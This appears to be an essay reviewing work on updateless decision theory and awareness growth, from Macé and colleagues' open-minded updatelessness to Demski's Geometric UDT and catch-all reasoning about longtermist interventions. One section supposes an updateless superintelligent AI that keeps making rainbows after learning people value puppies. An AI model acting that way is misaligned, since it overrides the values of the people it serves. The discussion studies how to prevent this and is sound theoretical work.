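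Macé and colleagues adopted the trees and information sets but gave plans a different role. In Heifetz and colleagues' theory, a player's strategy is the modeller's description of what she would do in each situation. She cannot hold the full strategy as a plan at the start, because she may be unaware of some of those situations. A player who has been surprised once may expect to be surprised again, so Heifetz and colleagues treat her plans as beliefs about her future actions, which she remains free to reconsider. An updateless agent is supposed to resist reconsidering its plans in this way. Open-minded updatelessness allows it to reconsider when it thinks of something new, but not when it only learns which of the possibilities it had already considered is true.

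Macé and colleagues also left out the economists' theory of how players choose. In that theory, a player who discovers something through an opponent's move tries to find a rational explanation for the move, and uses that explanation to predict what the opponent will do next. Alice makes no such inference when she sets her new prior, because she sets it from the point of view of time 0.

### The number that decides the example

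Whether Alice should swerve now depends only on p_h3(C), the probability of a newly discovered possibility. In an appendix, Macé and colleagues consider reverse Bayesianism as a way to set open-minded priors, but they acknowledge that the rule does not determine such probabilities.

Before the game, Alice gives the normal type probability 1. Afterwards she gives the crazy type some probability c and the normal type 1 − c. She began with only one type of predictor, so she has no ratio to preserve. Her beliefs about the predictor's moves do not provide one either, because she was certain which move the predictor would make for each policy she might follow. So the rule allows her to set c at 0.01, which makes always daring worth −0.1, or at 0.5, which makes it worth −5.

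Starting with more types would not solve the problem. Suppose Alice had divided normal predictors into patient and impatient ones, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Under reverse Bayesianism, their new probabilities would be 0.6(1 − c) and 0.4(1 − c). The ratio between them would stay at 1.5 for any c, but her choice between daring and swerving would depend only on c.

A catch-all would set an upper limit on c. If Alice had reserved 0.05 for predictors she had not thought of, and drew the crazy type's probability from this reserve, c could not exceed 0.05 and she should keep daring. If she had reserved 0.3, c could be above or below the threshold. But the limit is only as reliable as her original guess about predictors she could not describe. Wenmackers and Romeijn include a catch-all in their theory, but they represent it with sets of probability functions, which would not give Alice a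 single number.

Macé and colleagues do not accept reverse Bayesianism as a general rule even for ratios between old possibilities, citing objections by Mahtani and by Steele and Stefánsson. Another of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples resembles Alice's situation because it also concerns somebody's unexpected behaviour. A person sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just close friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to close friendship, so the ratio between the two old explanations changes.

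Later work on these objections has not supplied the missing number. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) separates revising one's awareness from extending one's beliefs to the new possibilities. He argues that Mahtani's cases of the shared flat and the coin require a theory of awareness revision before anyone can state a rule for belief extension. Alice has little trouble revising her awareness, because a predictor is either normal or crazy, but she needs help extending her beliefs.

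*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025), a preliminary draft, allows an agent to abandon its prior when it becomes aware of something new. The agent starts with several candidate priors and a degree of confidence in each. After a discovery, it revises both by reverse Bayesianism and uses the prior it is then most confident in. This is closer to what Macé and colleagues want, because the agent can reject its earlier view. However, the agent still has to start with the candidate priors and the confidence levels.

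### Priors as an input

Macé and colleagues treat the theory of priors as an input to their model, so they can say what a committed agent should do with a given prior without settling which prior is correct. The threshold of 1/10 holds however Alice arrives at her probability. They would ideally like a procedure that sets priors for any state of awareness, and they favour giving an agent general principles that it can reapply whenever it thinks of something new.

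Alice can reach opposite conclusions depending on which candidate principle she uses. Under the principle of indifference, she assigns equal probabilities to the normal and crazy types, so always daring has an expected value of −5 and she should swerve. Macé and colleagues offer this as an unrealistic illustration, and the result depends on how she lists the types. If she distinguishes ten kinds of normal predictor and one crazy kind, the crazy kind has probability 1/11 and she should dare.

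Macé and colleagues consider it slightly more realistic for Alice to think about the evolutionary processes that might have produced the predictor. Suppose she believes that 40 per cent of predictors from harshly competitive environments are crazy and that no others are. If she gives the predictor a 0.3 probability of coming from such an environment, p_h3(C) is 0.12 and she should swerve. If she gives it 0.2, p_h3(C) is 0.08 and she should dare, so a small difference in a speculative estimate can reverse her commitment. She could also favour simple or natural hypotheses, but Macé and colleagues expect that general methods of this kind will often require too much computation.

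Ordinary Bayesian theory also does not specify which priors to hold, as Karni and Vierø pointed out in defence of their own rule, but this omission matters more here. Bayesians who start with different priors often come closer to agreement as they gather evidence. Alice, however, cannot use the predictor's move to correct a poor prior for the crazy type, because she is supposed to judge her policy as if she had not seen the move.

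She also has to estimate how probable crazy predictors should have seemed before she saw one dare, even though she had not thought of them until then. She must put that observation aside when making the estimate. If it influences her, she will behave more like an agent that conditionalises and will lose some of the advantage of being updateless. Macé and colleagues give no test for whether she has put it aside.

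An agent may also discover a better principle for setting priors. Macé and colleagues think the agent should plausibly be able to revisit its commitments when this happens, but their definitions cover only the discovery of new possibilities. They also set aside uncertainty about logic and mathematics, where it is unclear what prior an agent should assign to a statement it could in principle prove or refute. They hope the research will eventually lead to concrete recommendations for people who oversee AGI systems, but so far it shows only how a commitment should depend on a probability that someone else must provide.

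Finally, they leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values, a question they connect to ontological crises. In their example, a crash is worth −10 to Alice both before and after she thinks of the crazy type. If the discovery also made a crash seem only half as bad to her, the threshold for swerving would rise from 1/10 to 1/5, and a prior of 0.15 would no longer be a reason to swerve.

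## Exploitation of open-minded agents, and later versions of the proposal

An open-minded Alice may change her plan when she thinks of the crazy predictor, and a normal predictor can exploit this. Suppose that after seeing a predictor dare, she decides she should have given the crazy type a prior of 0.2. She can keep daring or swerve.

| Policy | Against a normal predictor (0.8) | Against a crazy predictor (0.2) | Expected utility |
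|---|---|---|---|
| Keep daring | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice swerves because that is better overall. A normal predictor foresees this and dares, which makes her think of the crazy type and wins the predictor the game. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0, because the same predictor would have swerved to avoid a crash.

Macé and colleagues call this weakness awareness growth-exploitability. An agent has it if, for some priors and some type of adversary, the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and the policies the agent then considers best do worse against that adversary than the ones it considered best before. This comparison uses the agent's new beliefs.

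The comparison covers only one type of adversary. Across both types, Alice gains 1 on average by changing her plan, because she loses 1 with probability 0.8 and saves 9 with probability 0.2.

### Why optimality and unexploitability conflict

Neither of Alice's remaining policies is both optimal and unexploitable. If she keeps daring, no predictor can exploit her, but her expected payoff is −2, when swerving would give her −1. Swerving is optimal by her new prior, but it lets the normal predictor exploit her. The same conflict arises for any prior above 1/10.

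More generally, the conflict can occur when an adversary can reveal a fact that changes the agent's mind in the adversary's favour. Changing its mind must hurt the agent in the worlds where this adversary reveals the fact, but still be the best policy across all the worlds the agent might have been in. In such cases, no rule can guarantee both properties.

Macé and colleagues also define an unexploitable version of open-minded updatelessness. An agent that follows it revises its plan after a discovery unless the revision would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to the policies it accepted before. This agent is less rigid than a closed-minded one. For example, a board-game player who learns of a forgotten rule could change plans as long as no opponent would profit from having pointed the rule out.

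In Chicken, however, the unexploitable Alice always dares, no matter how common she now believes crazy predictors to be. If her prior on crazy predictors is 0.9, she follows a policy worth −9 to avoid losing 1 to a normal predictor that she has only a 10 per cent chance of meeting. She will also face this choice in practice, because any crazy predictor she meets will dare and so make her aware of its type. Macé and colleagues reject this version because it gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

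An open-minded agent might still choose to become closed-minded, but Macé and colleagues think it would need a reason. For example, it might want to save computation, or to prevent later discoveries that could give it beliefs or preferences it now rejects. Other agents might also respond better to a closed-minded policy, since a policy that is easier to simulate may be a more effective commitment. Their framework cannot determine when these reasons are strong enough, because it does not model an agent's beliefs about its own future awareness.

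### Objections to revoking a commitment

Dagon, a commenter on the post, argued that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in the ordinary game of Chicken, where a committed driver wins because she cannot change her mind. Dagon said that a driver who thinks some opponents may be irrational should include them in her probabilities from the start, before deciding whether to commit. Macé and colleagues agreed that Alice should include a catch-all for types of predictor she has not thought of, and that this could prevent some bad commitments. But she still has to decide what to do when she thinks of a specific new type.

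They also denied that she gives up value in the sense that matters. She may lose something to exploiters, but her policy is the best one by her revised prior. They described this as deferring to a version of herself that is aware of more.

Dagon's other objection was that Alice violates conservation of expected evidence, which requires a person's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after seeing the evidence. For example, if a filmgoer assigns probability 0.6 to a thriller and thinks there is an even chance that asking a friend will raise this to 0.8, she must also think there is an even chance that asking will lower it to 0.4. So if Alice expects to become more worried about crazy predictors, she should be more worried already.

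Macé and colleagues replied that Alice has no such expectation, because she has never thought of crazy predictors. This seems right. Before the game, Alice is certain that a predictor facing a committed driver will swerve, so she is certain that she will keep believing the predictor is normal. Her expected future probability for the normal type is therefore 1, the same as her current probability. She may suspect that her awareness will grow in some way, but she cannot infer from this which of her plans will come to look worse.

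Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the original post on commitment races, raised a harder objection. If agents revise their priors when they encounter unexpected behaviour, others can commit to "crazy" strategies to cause such revisions. An open-minded agent may give in to a threat once it becomes aware of it. Agents would then race to influence one another's awareness, much as they now have reason to race to commit.

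The authors answered that open-mindedness adds no new weakness, because an agent with the same prior would have swerved even if it had been aware of everything from the beginning. In their view, others have an incentive to reveal only what the agent would have wanted to know in advance. Agents would also have less reason to fear thinking further before they act, because they could correct a commitment based on a poor prior.

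This reply works when a discovery brings the agent closer to the choice it would make with full awareness, but an adversary can choose what to reveal. Suppose three quarters of the predictors Alice takes for crazy are bluffing and would turn aside at the last moment, without harming her. If she had thought of bluffers, she would give the truly crazy type a prior of only 0.05, so always daring would be worth −0.5 and she would dare. A normal predictor has a reason to mention the crazy type to her but not the bluffers.

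Another commenter compared the proposal to the philosopher Chris Meacham's paper *Binding and Its Consequences*. Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which appears in a footnote, an agent estimates its initial probabilities and then follows the plan with the highest expected utility under them. The authors agreed that the two ideas fit together. One could treat the initial probabilities as those the agent should have had if it had been more aware, so that they change when its awareness grows. The authors also noted that Meacham had applied such priors to awareness growth in another paper. Meacham's theory gives the proposal a precedent in academic philosophy, but it does not determine which initial probability Alice should choose.

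### Strategic advantage and learning

Martín Soto, who has worked with Abram Demski on updatelessness, argues that an agent must trade the strategic benefits of being updateless against the benefits of learning. Suppose Omega bases its offer on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, instead of on a coin toss. An agent that does not know the digit has good reason to plan to pay. If it later calculates the digit and acts on the result, it will refuse to pay whenever the result is unfavorable, and Omega will foresee this. But the digit might also be useful for other purposes, and the agent cannot predict all of them.

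The agent does not have to avoid information, since it can learn the digit and still pay. The hard part is deciding when to let its actions depend on what it learns. If it learns everything before deciding what to use, that decision will also depend on what it has learned, and others may be able to exploit the agent. If it decides in advance, it has to rely on starting beliefs that may be badly wrong, and two updateless agents with different starting beliefs may choose incompatible commitments.

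According to Soto, this trade-off remains under open-minded updatelessness, which is a way to look for partial commitments that seem beneficial given what the agent currently knows about strategy. An agent that responds to new possibilities but not to evidence about old ones has chosen one position between the extremes, and Alice's loss to the normal predictor is one disadvantage of that position.

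### Repeated offers on one coin toss

Demski's (2024) *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory) would allow an agent to learn more. It opens with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns every week and asks for another 100 dollars, referring to the same coin toss each time. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent 10,000 dollars for every week in which the agent would have given up its 100 dollars.

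A plan to pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars a week under the agent's starting beliefs, so an updateless agent pays forever. After 100 weeks, it has given Omega 10,000 dollars for the sake of an outcome that it has known since the first week did not occur. Demski suspects that many people would feel foolish by then, especially if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin. Several readers disagreed, and Demski conceded in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the example mainly convinces people who already share the intuition.

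Lizard World, another of Demski's examples, shows more clearly what can go wrong. Suppose an agent's prior gives equal probability to living on Earth and in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Before the coin is flipped, a policy of paying in a single mugging on Earth has an expected value of 4,950 dollars. If the lizards offer more than that for refusing, the updateless agent refuses on Earth, even after learning that it is not in the lizards' world. An agent that conditionalises would ignore the lizards' reward once it had ruled out their world.

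Even if the agent's prior gave the lizards a probability of only one in a million, a reward of about 5 billion dollars would be enough. An agent that has to learn what world it is in needs a broad prior, like AIXI's, and a broad prior includes many odd worlds. One reader objected that worlds rewarding an action might cancel out worlds punishing it. Demski agreed that the original claim was too strong, but still expected odd worlds to influence an updateless agent in many situations unless somebody had designed its prior to prevent this.

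As one possible remedy, Demski defines a condition called Eventual Learning. Let P_t be the beliefs the agent would have after conditionalising on everything it had observed by time t. At time t, the agent acts as an updateless agent would with the older beliefs P_f(t), where f(t) never decreases and eventually exceeds any number. For example, if f(t) is t/10 rounded down, then in week 50 the agent uses the beliefs it would have had in week 5.

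In week 10, such an agent stops paying for a coin it saw in week 1. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because it always chooses its policy using beliefs from before the latest toss. It therefore gets most of the benefit of being updateless without giving up money forever for the same unrealised outcome. Demski does not endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and the definition does not specify how slow the learning should be. It even allows f(t) = t, which makes the agent fully updateful, so that it conditionalises on all its evidence.

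These changes of probability differ from those Macé and colleagues had in mind, which respond to new possibilities or, as one of them commented, to reflection about how to set priors. An agent facing Omega has considered both sides of the coin from the beginning, so seeing the result does not make it aware of any new possibility, and Macé and colleagues' agent would keep paying. An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning stops paying because it eventually uses ordinary evidence.

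### Bargaining between outcomes

Demski also suggests treating the possible outcomes as parties that bargain over the agent's policy. Suppose the agent has 500 dollars and Omega will come five times. If the agent cares only about its average wealth, it should pay every time. Demski instead has the agent maximize the product of its final wealth under the two results of the coin, which is the Nash bargaining solution if each side would have nothing without an agreement.

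| Times the agent pays | Wealth if the coin favoured it | Wealth if it did not | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 25,250 | 0 |

The product is highest when the agent pays twice, which fits the intuition that the first few payments are reasonable and an endless series is not. However, this result depends on the assumption that each side would otherwise have nothing. If the alternative is keeping the 500 dollars, the losing side has no reason to agree to any payment. Demski acknowledges that the argument is only a sketch.

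One critic accepted that an agent could pay some of the time, but said this does not remove the trade-off between learning and strategy, because in each encounter the agent still either uses what it has learned or ignores it. Demski thought the two views were compatible.

### An AI that has to learn its prior

Demski begins the application to alignment by assuming that people have discovered the correct human utility function and can build a superintelligent AI that maximises it updatelessly. They still have to give the AI a prior. If the prior is too broad, the AI may sacrifice human interests to worlds that people do not believe in, as in the lizard example. If the prior contains too much information, the AI may refuse bargains that people would have wanted it to make.

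The obvious choice is to give the AI the prior that humans hold, but nobody knows exactly what that is. Suppose people have narrowed it down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and only the AI can discover which is right. If P₁ is right, an AI that stays updateless about this and keeps giving each candidate equal weight might cause a catastrophe. The AI should therefore update on which prior is correct, while remaining updateless about other matters.

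Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI, because they are still working out which prior they would endorse. An agent can think that someone else's beliefs, or its own later ones, are more accurate than its present beliefs without knowing them in detail. Bayesians express such trust with a reflection principle. If A trusts B's judgement about a statement X, then

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y.

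Under the formula, if A learns that B gives X the probability y, A should give X that probability too. An agent that followed this principle could in theory treat its future beliefs as more evidence and would never have to replace its prior. Demski objects that the agent may be unable to represent all the beliefs it might later hold, particularly if they are at least as complex as its present ones. Pettigrew found a similar obstacle to planning for awareness growth.

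A reader doubted that the AI needed a new decision theory. Suppose one of two envelopes contains 100 dollars, opening the other costs 10,000 dollars, and a long calculation shows which is which. An ordinary updateless AI with enough time would adopt the policy of doing the calculation and then opening the envelope with the 100 dollars. It can respond to evidence if its policy is to do so, so being updateless doesn't have to stop it from learning what people value.

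### Geometric UDT

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) explains when this reassurance fails and offers a concrete proposal. In its example, people are unsure whether they ultimately value puppies or rainbows, and they give each an even chance. A superintelligent AI will be able to find out which within seconds. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Anything else is worth nothing.

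If people care only about their actual world, the best policy is to find out what they value and make that. The result changes if they also care about what the AI would have done in the other world. Demski calls hypotheses that people have such values "nosy neighbors". The table gives the expected utility of each policy when people care only about their actual world and when they care about both worlds equally.

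| Policy | Only the actual world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

When both worlds count, an updateless AI makes rainbows even after discovering that people value puppies. One could assign nosy hypotheses probability zero, but Demski thinks human values may be nosy. For instance, somebody may care about patterns in mathematics, which do not depend on which world is actual.

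Geometric UDT divides the prior into hypotheses and applies Nash bargaining to them. The fallback, if they reach no agreement, is what an updateful AI would do. The AI then chooses the policy that maximises the product, over all hypotheses i, of the gains

U_i(policy) − U_i(fallback),

where U_i is the expected utility if hypothesis i is true. No gain may be negative. Without this restriction, as one commenter noticed, losses of 10 and 20 would multiply to 200 and look like an excellent result.

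In the example, the fallback gives 100 if people value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Always making rainbows would reduce the puppy figure to 0, so the AI cannot adopt that policy. No other policy raises one figure without lowering the other. Both could rise if values had diminishing returns. Suppose the value of rainbows or puppies in each world is proportional to the square root of the share of that world they fill. Dividing each world equally between rainbows and puppies would then raise the two figures to about 141 and 127.

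Demski distinguishes the honest prior, which represents the agent's actual uncertainty, from the fair prior, which would justify the bargain. The honest prior is 0.5 for each hypothesis. The fair prior is about 0.47 for rainbows and 0.53 for puppies. Under the fair prior, the bargain maximises expected utility, and always making rainbows is no better than making what people value. The AI acts on probabilities it does not believe to protect people from a policy that would ignore what they turn out to want.

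One critic replied that if people care about both worlds equally, rainbows are the right choice because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the even odds represent what people want. But if the odds represent ignorance of their true values, always making rainbows would be a preventable disaster for people who value puppies. Demski and the critic disagree about whether to maximise expected utility or to guarantee a tolerable result whichever hypothesis is true.

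Bargaining also fails if two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to everything, because no policy can be an improvement under both. The product of the gains is always zero, so the AI has no reason to choose a policy that is better under every other hypothesis. Armstrong's cautious agents have a similar problem with opposite rewards. Demski expects many such pairs when a machine learns values from data, and suggests requiring agreement only from a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes human values.

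The result may also depend on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. In counterfactual mugging, if a single hypothesis covers both outcomes of the coin flip, a policy of paying does better than the fallback under that hypothesis, so the AI pays. If each outcome is a separate hypothesis, paying does worse than the fallback under one of them, so the AI refuses.

Neither of Demski's posts uses the economic or philosophical literature on unawareness. *Geometric UDT* credits Macé and colleagues, but its bargain includes only hypotheses the agent has already listed. If the crazy predictor has never occurred to Alice, bargaining between her existing hypotheses gives it no weight. She would have to add it and bargain again, which brings back the question of what prior to give it.

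LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page, which Demski edited in May 2026, defines the idea as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The definition is broad enough to cover these later versions. The page lists no posts from 2026.

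## Putting a value on consequences nobody has thought of

When Alice thinks of the crazy predictor, she needs a probability for it, but she already knows how bad a crash would be for her. Someone who must decide before making a discovery has a harder task, because she needs both a probability and a value for the unknown possibility. The problem is worst for longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are especially important morally. Many of those effects may be ones nobody has imagined.

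### How the problem reached longtermism

Writers on long-term risk, such as Nick Bostrom and Brian Tomasik, had long worried about "crucial considerations", facts or arguments that would reverse a judgement about which actions do good. Joe Roussos connected this worry with the theory of unawareness in a 2021 talk, "Unawareness for Longtermists", at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. He argued that people are probably unaware of the most significant long-run effects of their actions. Unawareness is much less of a problem for an organisation like GiveWell, which looks for charities that help particular groups of people soon.

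Two other works from 2021 discuss the problem. Steele and Stefánsson devote the last part of *Beyond Uncertainty* to agents who expect their awareness to grow. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), includes a short section on "conscious unawareness", which means knowing that one has overlooked relevant considerations. Unlike Armstrong, they borrow directly from the philosophy of unawareness, taking the distinction between refinement and expansion from Richard Bradley and from then-unpublished work by Steele and Stefánsson.

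By November 2024, the Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) had a section on cluelessness, unawareness and deep uncertainty. In March 2025, the philosopher David Thorstad wrote a blog post on unawareness in a series named after his paper *The scope of longtermism*. In the paper, he argues that longtermism may hold for fewer decisions than its supporters think. According to Harris's *Summary*, one of his reasons is option unawareness, which means that people may fail to recognise the options that are best for the long term even when they have them.

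### Greaves and MacAskill's answers

Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have thought of the benefits of science or the value of bringing the scientific and industrial revolutions forward. They might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. People today may be making mistakes just as large. Greaves and MacAskill nevertheless think unawareness requires no major change to Bayesian decision theory, and they give three reasons.

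The first concerns refinement. People know that their models are coarse and that finer distinctions might change their decisions. Learning which of the known possibilities is true might also change them. A decision can still be rational given what a person knows at the time, even if more knowledge would have changed it.

This is right about what rationality requires, but the analogy with missing information is incomplete. Suppose a village fair is worth 10 in dry weather and −4 in wet weather, and each is equally likely. The expected value of 3 already accounts for the organiser's uncertainty about the weather. But if she has never considered that wet weather might flood the field, her figure of −4 doesn't account for a flood. Her estimate allows for consequences she has overlooked only if she has deliberately adjusted it to do so.

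The second answer provides such an adjustment for expansion. A decision-maker can add a catch-all to her model and give it a probability and a utility. If she later describes part of the catch-all, her estimate may change, but this does not make her earlier decision irrational.

The third answer concerns option unawareness, in which the best options may be ones nobody has considered. People can still compare the options they have. Greaves and MacAskill only need to show that some available option has large expected benefits for the far future, which can be true even if a better option is undiscovered. This answer works for overlooked options but not for overlooked consequences of the options already under consideration.

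They add that the estimates in their paper are reasonable even after allowing for unawareness, but they do not say what probability or utility they gave the catch-all. Roussos's talk and Thorstad's post both identify this as the gap in the proposal.

### How the catch-all can reverse a decision

Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar radiation management as a case where the gap matters. One version of this technique would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, much as large volcanic eruptions do. Nobody has tried this at anything close to the scale needed to counter climate change, and even the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative says that most of the possible side effects are unknown.

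They represent the decision as a table with a row for each option, a column for each event the policy-maker has thought of, and a last column headed "??". This catch-all column represents a broad class of possibilities that she suspects she has missed and might later be able to describe, but it need not include every possibility she is unaware of.

Let p be the probability of the catch-all, k the average value of going ahead if one of the known events occurs, and u its average value if the catch-all occurs. All values are relative to not going ahead. The expected value of going ahead is then

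EV = (1 − p) × k + p × u.

Suppose p is 0.2 and k is 10. The known part contributes 8, and the total depends on u.

| u | Known part | Catch-all part | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| −20 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| −40 | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| −60 | 8 | −12 | −4 |

The policy-maker should go ahead if u is above −40 and refrain if it is below. In general, the threshold is u = −(1 − p)k/p. It would be −10 if p were 0.5, and −190 if p were 0.05.

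The value u is a difference between two options, because refraining can also lead to surprises. If unforeseen events would be worth −50 with solar radiation management and −30 in a world that kept warming without it, u is −20. An unknown disaster that would be equally bad either way does not affect the choice.

A policy-maker can therefore rationally refrain even if she prefers to go ahead in every event she can describe. Steele and Stefánsson point out that her choices then reveal something about her view of the catch-all. If she refrains with the numbers above, she must value it below −40. Inferring her attitude this way gives no reason to think it is correct.

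The same calculation applies to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a billion dollars spent on detecting asteroids could lower the chance of a collision this century by 1 in 120,000. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the spending has important effects nobody has thought of. If those effects would on average raise the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by more than about 1 in 1,200, the spending does more harm than good in expectation.

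The number of future lives at stake doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies the benefit and the harm equally. Greaves and MacAskill's very large estimates of the value of the future therefore provide no safety margin against unforeseen effects of this kind. Roussos and Karim Jebari make a related argument in a talk announced on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many existential risks have tiny probabilities, so efforts to reduce them may have side effects that pose larger risks.

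### Learning from past surprises

Grant and Quiggin's inductive reasoning offers a way to estimate p and u. They argue that an agent who expects her awareness to grow has to judge probabilities by induction from experience and evaluate her options by rules of thumb. She looks at similar decisions in the past, counts how often something important and unforeseen happened, and judges how good or bad it was. If she has often overlooked things in decisions above a certain level of complexity, she should expect to do so again in the next decision that complex.

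Steele and Stefánsson apply this to solar radiation management. A policy-maker might give the catch-all a negative value because the unforeseen results of major technological changes have tended to disrupt natural and social systems. They think such reasoning is fairly ordinary. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may consider "some unusual road incident" and judge how likely one is and how bad it would be, without listing every possible incident.

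According to Steele and Stefánsson, Karni and Vierø later treat the catch-all's value as a measure of how much the agent likes being surprised. The philosopher Laurie Paul doubts that people can evaluate experiences they have never had, except by the value of discovery itself. That value may be enough for someone deciding whether to visit an arts festival to find new artists, but it would be a poor basis for a decision about the climate.

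Suppose the policy-maker finds ten comparable projects. Four had important unforeseen consequences, with an average value of −10. If k is again 10, the expected value of going ahead is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. She might instead count only the five projects that altered a whole natural system. If three of these had such consequences, with an average value of −20, the expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8. Whether she goes ahead therefore depends on which set of past cases, or reference class, she uses.

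When someone uses past cases to estimate unforeseen consequences, it also matters how long she waits before judging those cases. Few people knew before the 1970s that industry was warming the planet, so a historian who assessed the surprises of industrialisation in 1930 would have left out one of the largest. Induction works best where the important effects appear quickly and many similar cases exist. Biological pest control comes closer to meeting these conditions, because ecologists can often see within years whether an introduced insect has attacked the wrong plants.

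### Why unknown harms and benefits may not cancel

It would be simpler to assume that unknown harms and benefits balance, so that u is zero and the decision depends only on known effects. Greaves and MacAskill accept something like this for trivial choices. The remote side effects of going to one shop instead of another plausibly cancel in expectation, because nobody has reason to expect them to be good rather than bad.

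They deny that the same reasoning applies to large philanthropic decisions. Money for AI safety is meant to make AI safer, and they think it would be too pessimistic to assume that it is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse. If there can be systematic reasons to expect known effects to be mostly good or mostly bad, there can be such reasons for unknown effects too.

For a new technology, some of these reasons conflict. The record of past technologies suggests that unforeseen harms may outweigh unforeseen benefits. But people tend to judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions, so they may think of objections to acting more readily than reasons in favour. The considerations they have missed would then tend to favour action. Hydropower in Iceland is an example of a technology with an unforeseen benefit. When Icelanders built their first hydropower plant in 1904,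 some people thought importing coal was a viable alternative, and nobody counted the greenhouse gas emissions that hydropower would avoid.

To conclude that u is zero, someone would have to show that all such reasons have exactly equal weight. If she can say only that u lies between −100 and 50, the expected value in the first example lies between −12 and 18. If a small new piece of evidence then raises both ends of her range for u by 5, the expected value lies between −11 and 19, and she still cannot tell whether to go ahead. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield calls this insensitivity to mild sweetening. DiGiovanni (2025) bases a general argument on such ranges in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*.

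### Determinative unawareness

In October 2025, a critic of longtermism introduced the term "determinative unawareness". A person has it if she is unaware of some possible outcomes of her options, and considering them would change how the options compare.

The critic's example is Lola, a longtermist considering a donation to a campaign for large-scale solar geoengineering (also called solar radiation management). Even if she knew the main effects of geoengineering over the next century, they would be a tiny part of what she cares about. Knowing its effect on the climate in the very long run would not be enough either, because she also has to consider whether it would make wars over resources more likely, weaken ecosystems, or commit humanity to a technology it could not abandon. Each of these could change the chance of an existential catastrophe through mechanisms she does not know about.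 By contrast, someone choosing a present for an old friend can usually ignore consequences she has not thought of, because she is not trying to improve the whole future.

Lola cannot confirm that her unawareness is determinative, because to do so she would need to know the outcomes she has missed. She can only have evidence that it probably is. The critic's evidence is how often longtermists have found considerations that reversed their earlier judgements.

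A participant in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni, doubts this record. In the participant's experience, effective altruists used to talk a lot about crucial considerations but have mostly stopped. To the participant, their current discussions look like more precise versions of those from 2016, and some supposed cases of unawareness were known risks that people had misjudged. This is some evidence that fewer surprises remain to be found, but ten years of discussion in one community is a short record for judging effects that may last millions of years.

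Lola's present estimate can be rational even if reversals are frequent. Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle called Awareness Reflection, which extends conservation of expected evidence to a person who expects to become more aware without anything else changing, and a similar principle for preferences. Suppose Lola values the donation at 4 and thinks greater awareness would change this to either 20 or −12, with equal probability. The sign has an even chance of changing, but the average is still 4, so she has no reason to change her estimate now. If she expected to end up at 4 or −12 with equal probability, the average would be −4 and she should already oppose donating.

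This supports Greaves and MacAskill's claim that a decision can be rational before a discovery that would reverse it. However, Steele and Stefánsson apply the principle for probabilities only when the expected future value is well defined, which it isn't if Lola has no reasonable way to say which later estimates are likely.

The critic accepts that induction could in principle put a value on unforeseen consequences, but objects that longtermists have no suitable reference class. Nobody has observed how an intervention affected the total welfare of all beings over millions of years, so there is no record of how its unforeseen consequences turned out. Induction is therefore least useful for these long-term effects, where unawareness matters most. Longtermists can respond by choosing actions whose value depends less on the details of the future, or by arguing that shorter historical records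 are relevant.

### Keeping options open

One widely supported strategy is to preserve option value, the benefit of being able to choose later with better information. Preventing extinction or a permanent totalitarian government would leave future people free to correct today's mistakes. Greaves and MacAskill also suggest funding research into how to improve the far future, or investing money until a good opportunity appears.

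They argue that such a fund could last. In 1790, Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, to pay out over two hundred years. By 1990, the gifts had grown to almost $5 million for Boston and $2.3 million for Philadelphia. Even a 90 per cent chance that future governments would misuse a fund within a century amounts to a risk of only about 2 per cent a year, and they expect investment returns to exceed that.

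Keeping options open is good only if future people use them well enough to outweigh any harm caused along the way. The critic doubts that anyone can establish that they will. A surviving civilisation might end factory farming, or it might spread wild animal suffering to other planets. It might also create enormous numbers of digital minds whose lives nobody can now assess. If it is unclear whether the survival of future people would be good overall, it is also unclear whether giving them more money or knowledge would be good.

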